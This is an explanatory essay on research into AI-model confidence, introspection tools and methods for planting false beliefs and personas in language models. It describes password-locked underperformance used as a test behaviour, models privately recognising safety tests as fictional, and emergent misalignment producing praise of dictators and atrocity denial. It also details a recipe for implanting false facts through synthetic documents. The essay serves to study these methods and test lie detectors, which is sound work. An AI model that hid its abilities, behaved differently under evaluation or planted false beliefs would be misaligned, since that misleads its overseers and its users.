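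Adjusting a model's stated confidence can bring it closer to the model's accuracy, but can't correct the order in which it ranks its answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points in four models, and by 3.2 points or less after an adjustment based on labelled answers. Such an adjustment keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so if a model states more confidence in a wrong answer than in a right one, the adjusted figure for the wrong answer will still be at least as high.

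*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a possible reason for the mismatch. In Qwen-2.5-7B, linear probes accounted for 85 percent of the variance in stated confidence and 55 percent of the variance in actual accuracy. The directions they used were almost perpendicular (cosine below 0.04), so the model seems to represent information about its accuracy separately from the confidence it states. The two could still be correlated, however, because activations can vary along both directions together.

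### Which states can reach speech

People can describe a plan to go shopping but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this contrast to introduce research on a similar division in language models. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that finds the words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

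The researchers calculate how a small change to the activations h at layer ℓ would affect the final layer at the current token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 texts to obtain a matrix J:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The averaging is meant to separate what the model is generally ready to put into words from what it happens to write in one context.

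When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only the numbers, but the lens also showed words such as "halfway" and "done". In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" or "fictional" even though the output didn't mention any suspicion that the scenario wasn't real. Suppressing these representations left the model able to write fluently, but it struggled with complex reasoning. These representations are only a small part of what the model represents at any moment, and the rest may be unavailable for it to report. A model that fails to describe the rest therefore may not be concealing anything.

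The words the lens shows don't establish what the model believes. If it shows "poverty" and "low" during the campaign conversation, the model may believe that poverty is low, or it may only be preparing to write what the campaign office wants. The basic version of the lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to express.

Training a model to describe its beliefs could alter those beliefs. In one experiment in the same paper, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations without interruptions, and words such as "honest" began to appear in the lens. Suppressing the corresponding representations largely reversed the improvement.

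*Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a way to keep the training separate from the model under examination. The researchers make many versions of one model and train each to show a different known behaviour, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when the user supplies a password. They then train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make every version describe its own behaviour. During this training, the weights that produce the behaviours stay fixed. If M is the original model, Δᵢ the change that produces behaviour i and A the adapter, the training teaches

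M + Δᵢ + A to describe behaviour i.

The researchers use the same adapter for every version of the model, so it can't succeed by always giving one description. They test it on versions left out of the training, and an examiner can remove it afterwards. If one of these versions correctly described its behaviour, that would mean its weights contained information about the behaviour and the adapter enabled it to report that information, even if it would not have done so unaided.

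Causal bypass remains possible, because the adapter might detect a side effect of the training instead of the behaviour. For example, a model trained to require a password might also write shorter answers. Researchers could check for this by removing the password behaviour but keeping the short answers, then seeing whether the adapter still makes the model describe a password.

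## Testing the methods on planted beliefs and personas

When a model's answer and a probe's reading disagree, either could be wrong. To learn how far to trust each method, an examiner has to test it on models whose beliefs are already known.

Researchers can test these methods on models with planted beliefs. They might train one copy of a model on thousands of documents that put the 2020 poverty rate at 9 percent, and train another copy only to reply "9 percent" when someone asks for the rate. A good method should distinguish the two. But researchers know only which claim they tried to plant, not whether the model came to believe it. If the model gives up the claim when challenged, it may never have really believed it, or it may have believed it until the challenge persuaded it otherwise. It therefore helps to plant the same claim in several ways and to use claims that differ in plausibility.

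### Four ways to plant a belief

The quickest way to plant a belief is to state it in the instructions before the conversation. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps whatever it learned about the subject in training.

Researchers can also edit the weights directly. AlphaEdit, one such method, treats a weight matrix W in one layer as a lookup table. The activations for a subject serve as the key k, and multiplying them by W gives a value that leads to the answer. To change the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F, the program looks for a change Δ such that

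(W + Δ)k = v′ and ΔK₀ ≈ 0,

where v′ leads to "450°F" and K₀ contains the keys of many other facts, which the edit should leave alone.

Synthetic document training imitates the way a model learns facts in pre-training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this procedure:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including its causes and consequences.
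2. Have a language model invent kinds of document that could appear in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then write and revise 40,000 of them.
3. Put the same short marker at the start of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the model learns the claim without bringing it up everywhere.
4. Train the model to predict this text.

The documents average about 500 tokens, which makes 20 million tokens per claim. Writing them cost about $80.

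Finally, researchers can train a model to adopt a persona. A model trained to answer as Charles Darwin learns to assert a whole set of Darwin's opinions, including some now known to be false.

### How deeply a planted belief goes

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims by how much each conflicted with the model's existing knowledge.

| Group | Claims | Example | What the model already knows |
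|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge contradicts it |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Closer inspection contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Reports of the event contradict it |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 | Nothing contradicts it |

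Claims about events after the model's training cutoff are a weak test of whether a belief can be replaced, because the model has no belief to replace. The paper also lists as false the claim that attacks in June 2025 killed or injured Minnesota legislators, which is true.

The researchers compared document training with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective set. They then measured belief depth, their term for how much a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training.

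#### Using the claim

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should act on that belief even when nobody asks about the temperature. To test this, the researchers gave models practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked models about the belief's consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, and had them make rough calculations, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

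Prompted and document-trained models both used most of the planted claims in this way, though they used the egregious ones less often. Document-trained models also gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all their training documents were in English. The edited models mostly failed. AlphaEdit works best on short associations, such as a country and its capital, so the researchers had to break each story into many single-sentence edits. The edits did not combine into one story when they had too little context, and too much context put information about the rest of the sentence into the key.

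Direct questions can fail to reveal that a belief is shallow. When the researchers trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of the description, the models did about as well on direct questions as those trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones.

The scoring may exaggerate the success rates. A judge model decided whether each response fitted the planted claim or the real fact, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses. If 48 of 100 responses fit the planted claim, 12 fit the real fact and 40 are ambiguous, this method reports a belief rate of 80 percent.

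#### Defending the claim

Prompted and document-trained models behaved very differently when researchers challenged the planted claim. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim for four turns.

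| Test | Claims planted by prompting | Claims planted by document training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and indirect questions | The model usually used them | The model usually used them, except egregious ones |
| Warning that it had learned something false | Belief fell substantially | Belief fell slightly |
| Finding errors in a text | Belief fell substantially | The model usually missed the error, except in the least plausible claims |
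| Four-turn debate | The model often gave way | The model kept most claims |
| Ordinary truth probe | Usually scored as true | Usually scored as true, except the most egregious |

Some of the debates were weak tests. In the published one about Kansas, the opponent argued that a 52–48 vote was too close to trigger an immediate abortion ban, but never told the model that voters had in fact rejected the amendment. When a simulated web search gave document-trained models a detailed account of the truth, their belief in the planted claim fell substantially. But for most kinds of claim, a false account from the same search shifted the original model's belief about as much, so the drop doesn't show that the trained models had retained the true belief.

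Another test helps separate belief from pretence. The researchers told the original model to pretend that a claim was true, then described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. The pretending model gave up subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff much more often than the document-trained model.

Longer reasoning hardly helped. The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, then told it to look for contradictions and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position during its reasoning in 10 percent of cases or fewer. The model might do better after training that rewards questioning its own assumptions.

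#### A law of gravity that the model used and rejected

Newton's law gives the force between two masses as F = Gm₁m₂/r², so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The planted version replaces r² with r³, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. The document-trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the false law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false.

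An examiner who set only physics problems would have concluded that the model believed the false law, while one who asked only for a critique would have concluded that it did not. The request to look for an error may have prompted the model to name one, but the same request seldom exposed the more plausible planted claims. More likely, training added the false law without removing the correct one, and each kind of question brought out a different law. If so, on a dispositional account, the model has no single belief about gravity, only different dispositions in different settings.

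#### Two kinds of probe

With the ordinary truth probe, a false claim counted as planted only if the probe scored it as true and the real fact as false. By this standard, prompting worked nearly as well as document training, even though the prompted models had easily given up the planted claims in conversation. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post about earlier work on document training, argues that a high score for a prompted model should count against the measure of belief. The probe may still have correctly measured the prompted model's state at that moment, but if so, that state was too easily changed to be much of a belief.

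Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter probe. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained the model on. They fitted the probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. Because some of the planted claims were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting synthetic training.

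This probe identified most of the planted claims as false, but it missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. According to Slocum and colleagues, a successful probe suggests that the model's activations still represent the truth even if its answers don't. But this probe may have relied on something else, because the researchers found that it responded to features for hypothetical situations and for whether something is normal or surprising. The synthetic documents contained words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so part of the probe's success may come from the documents' style.

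### Making a model believe its prompt

Document training requires a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a labelled section of its instructions. They generated about 10,000 false claims and 200 to 500 documents for each. Every training example had a claim in the labelled section, followed by a document written as if the claim were true. They tested the model on claims that were not in the training data.

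Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on a claim from the prompt without mentioning that it came from there. On simple questions about new claims, the rate was 9 percent for the original Qwen3-8B, 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase from 100 to 10,000 claims added about 10 points. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower on two public collections of false claims.

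The measure combines believing a claim with treating it as one's own knowledge. When the original model went along with a claim, it almost always named the prompt as its source. This counted as a failure, although a person who reads in a leaflet that the poverty rate was 9 percent may believe it and still mention the leaflet.

On questions about consequences and rough calculations, the new model did almost as well as models trained on a single claim, except for claims about events after the cutoff. It did worse when a user asked whether it was sure and then mentioned authoritative sources that disagreed. Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting on a claim without naming its source in its answer or its reasoning. This raised the belief rate, but it might only have taught the model not to mention the source. They acknowledge that training directly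 on the measure makes the results harder to trust.

They therefore looked for signs of disbelief with the Jacobian lens, which finds words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce. When the original model processed text that followed a false claim, the lens found words such as "false" and "mistaken" much more often than when there was no false claim. In the trained model, it found them no more often than during honest recall of true facts. Models trained on one false claim still showed such words for other false claims, so document training doesn't simply remove them for all false claims.

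Two things weaken this evidence. The trained model also showed fewer of these words for false claims outside the labelled section, so part of the drop was not specific to the claims it was supposed to believe. The researchers had fitted the lens to the original model, and training may have changed how the model represents falsity.

### Personas and emergent misalignment

A persona is a harder test for dialogue because the model is supposed to sound sincere. Sturgeon and colleagues chose historical characters because it is fairly clear what Darwin or his contemporaries would have accepted, and a modern model should know which of those claims turned out to be false. They sorted claims by whether they are true today and whether the character would have endorsed them. The following examples are for Darwin.

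| | Darwin would endorse | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | An invisible aether carries light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The most important comparison is between false claims the character would endorse and false claims it would not. If a probe's score rises only for the first kind, the persona has affected more than the model's general willingness to accept falsehoods.

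The researchers studied 15 personas, with 120 claims of each main kind. They induced a persona by describing the character in the instructions, by giving the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers, or by fine-tuning it on 300 answers in character. They also used Open Character Training, a longer process that trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's voice and views, then trains it on self-descriptions in character.

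For comparison, the researchers trained models to show emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on other subjects. For example, a model trained on harmful medical advice might praise a dictator. Their Llama version gave misaligned answers to 6 percent of open-ended questions, compared with none before training.

To compare models, the researchers rescaled each probe's scores as

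(s − F) / (T − F),

where s is the score for a claim and F and T are the average scores for known false and true statements. A score of 0 is therefore typical of a falsehood and 1 of a truth. For the dialogue tests, they put a claim in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked a new question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

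| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims the model defended | Claims the model reasoned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned persona | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models fine-tuned to adopt a persona identified themselves as the character in 98.4 percent of answers, but the probe scores for the character's false beliefs hardly changed, and the models usually withdrew those claims when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues give an example in which the Darwin persona asserts that the aether carries light, then says that he is no physicist and should not have sounded so certain.

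A modest character who did believe in the aether might say the same, so a persona that withdraws the claim in character may still believe it. But the fine-tuned personas defended 64.9 percent of the claims that both the character and modern science accept. Modesty alone would not explain why they defended these claims so much more often than the ones science now rejects, unless the characters were much surer of the true ones.

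The misaligned models defended their falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (for Llama, 56 percent of the time against 35 percent), so general stubbornness doesn't fully explain the result. The 0.28 rise in the probe score is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while the dialogue results appear to cover all 13 categories of claim, including harmless ones. The table therefore doesn't compare speech and activations on the same claims. It also compares atrocity denial in the misaligned models with obsolete science in the personas, so some of the difference between them may come from the subject.

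#### What the probes might have measured

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may respond to coherence or to how likely a statement is, and that a character's false beliefs sound more plausible than the simple falsehoods used to fit the probes. The scores support this warning, since the character's false beliefs already averaged about 0.38 before fine-tuning and rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, after it. Without that baseline, an examiner might have mistaken a score near the halfway point for a sign of a partly adopted belief.

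Training can also rotate the truth direction, so the researchers fitted a new probe to each trained model. For the misaligned Llama, the new direction was about 55 degrees from the original (a cosine of about 0.58). The original probe showed an equal or larger rise for misalignment, which makes that result more secure.

The choice of probe matters more for the other methods. With Open Character Training, a new probe gave lower scores to modern truths that the character would reject, but the original probe did not. In a behavioural test, the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, which supports the new probe. For fine-tuned personas, the paper reports that the character's false beliefs gained 0.93 relative to other falsehoods, apparently in the probe's raw units. With a new probe and the rescaled measure, the difference was −0.03.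 The claim that fine-tuning selectively protects a character's beliefs in the activations therefore depends on how one measures it.

The 0.12 figure for Open Character Training is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the same value as a difference between two kinds of claim at layer 30. Layer 30 is one of the shallower layers where the paper's plain-text probe failed on Llama's chats.

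### Where dialogue and probes disagreed

The planted cases show errors in both directions.

| Case | Dialogue tests | Probe | Evidence that would mislead alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in the prompt | The model uses it but gives way under challenge | Ordinary probe scores it as true | The ordinary probe, or tasks without a challenge |
| Plausible claim from document training | The model uses and defends it | Ordinary probe scores it as true | Neither |
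| Fine-tuned persona | The model asserts it but usually withdraws it | Little change | The assertion |
| Some claims after misalignment training | The model asserts and defends them | Little change | The probe |

Prompting made the ordinary probe classify false claims as true in Slocum and colleagues' study, but it barely affected the activations in the persona study. The difference probably comes from the instructions. Slocum and colleagues used the most persuasive prompt they could find for one particular claim, while the persona prompts described a character and left the model to infer what he would think. A model can infer a character's opinions without treating them as facts.

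Probe scores matched the models' defense of individual claims only weakly, even where the overall patterns agreed. In the fine-tuned personas, the models defended about 7 percent of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27 percent of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was 0.21, so the probe score accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in what the models defended. The score can help compare groups of claims, but it is a poor predictor of whether a model will defend a particular claim.

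### How far planted beliefs resemble ordinary ones

A model learns the real poverty rate from many sources that also discuss wages, benefits and unemployment. It learns a planted rate late in training, from a concentrated set of documents that all support it. The results on planted beliefs apply to ordinary ones only if this difference doesn't matter much.

Document training worked better for claims to which the model already assigned a higher probability, as one would expect if the model weighed new information against old. The probability the original model gave to the false option on a multiple-choice question accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in most later measures of belief, and was a better predictor than the model's own rating of the claim's plausibility. Document training also worked at least as well on larger models as on smaller ones.

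Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each training document stating that its contents were false. The models still believed all but the egregious claims, although they easily recognised the notice when asked about it. But when the researchers trained a model on chats that told it to pretend the claims were true, it didn't accept them without that instruction. Training on a falsehood can therefore lead a model to believe it or only to pretend it's true, depending on how the examples present it.

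Planted beliefs also have side effects that ordinary beliefs may not have. When a model was trained without the marker and the web pages to believe that regulators had unanimously backed an ALS drug, it mentioned the drug in conversations that had little to do with it. Even with those precautions, models often revealed the planted claim when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while their own model kept most of this ability.

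A lie detector tested on planted beliefs might succeed by picking up such traces, then fail on a belief from ordinary training. Planting true claims in the same way, as Slocum and colleagues did for their stricter probe, is a useful control. To check whether the original knowledge survives, researchers could plant 100 false claims and train the model to correct 50 of them. If it then corrected the other 50 without being shown the answers, the planting had hidden the original knowledge without removing it.
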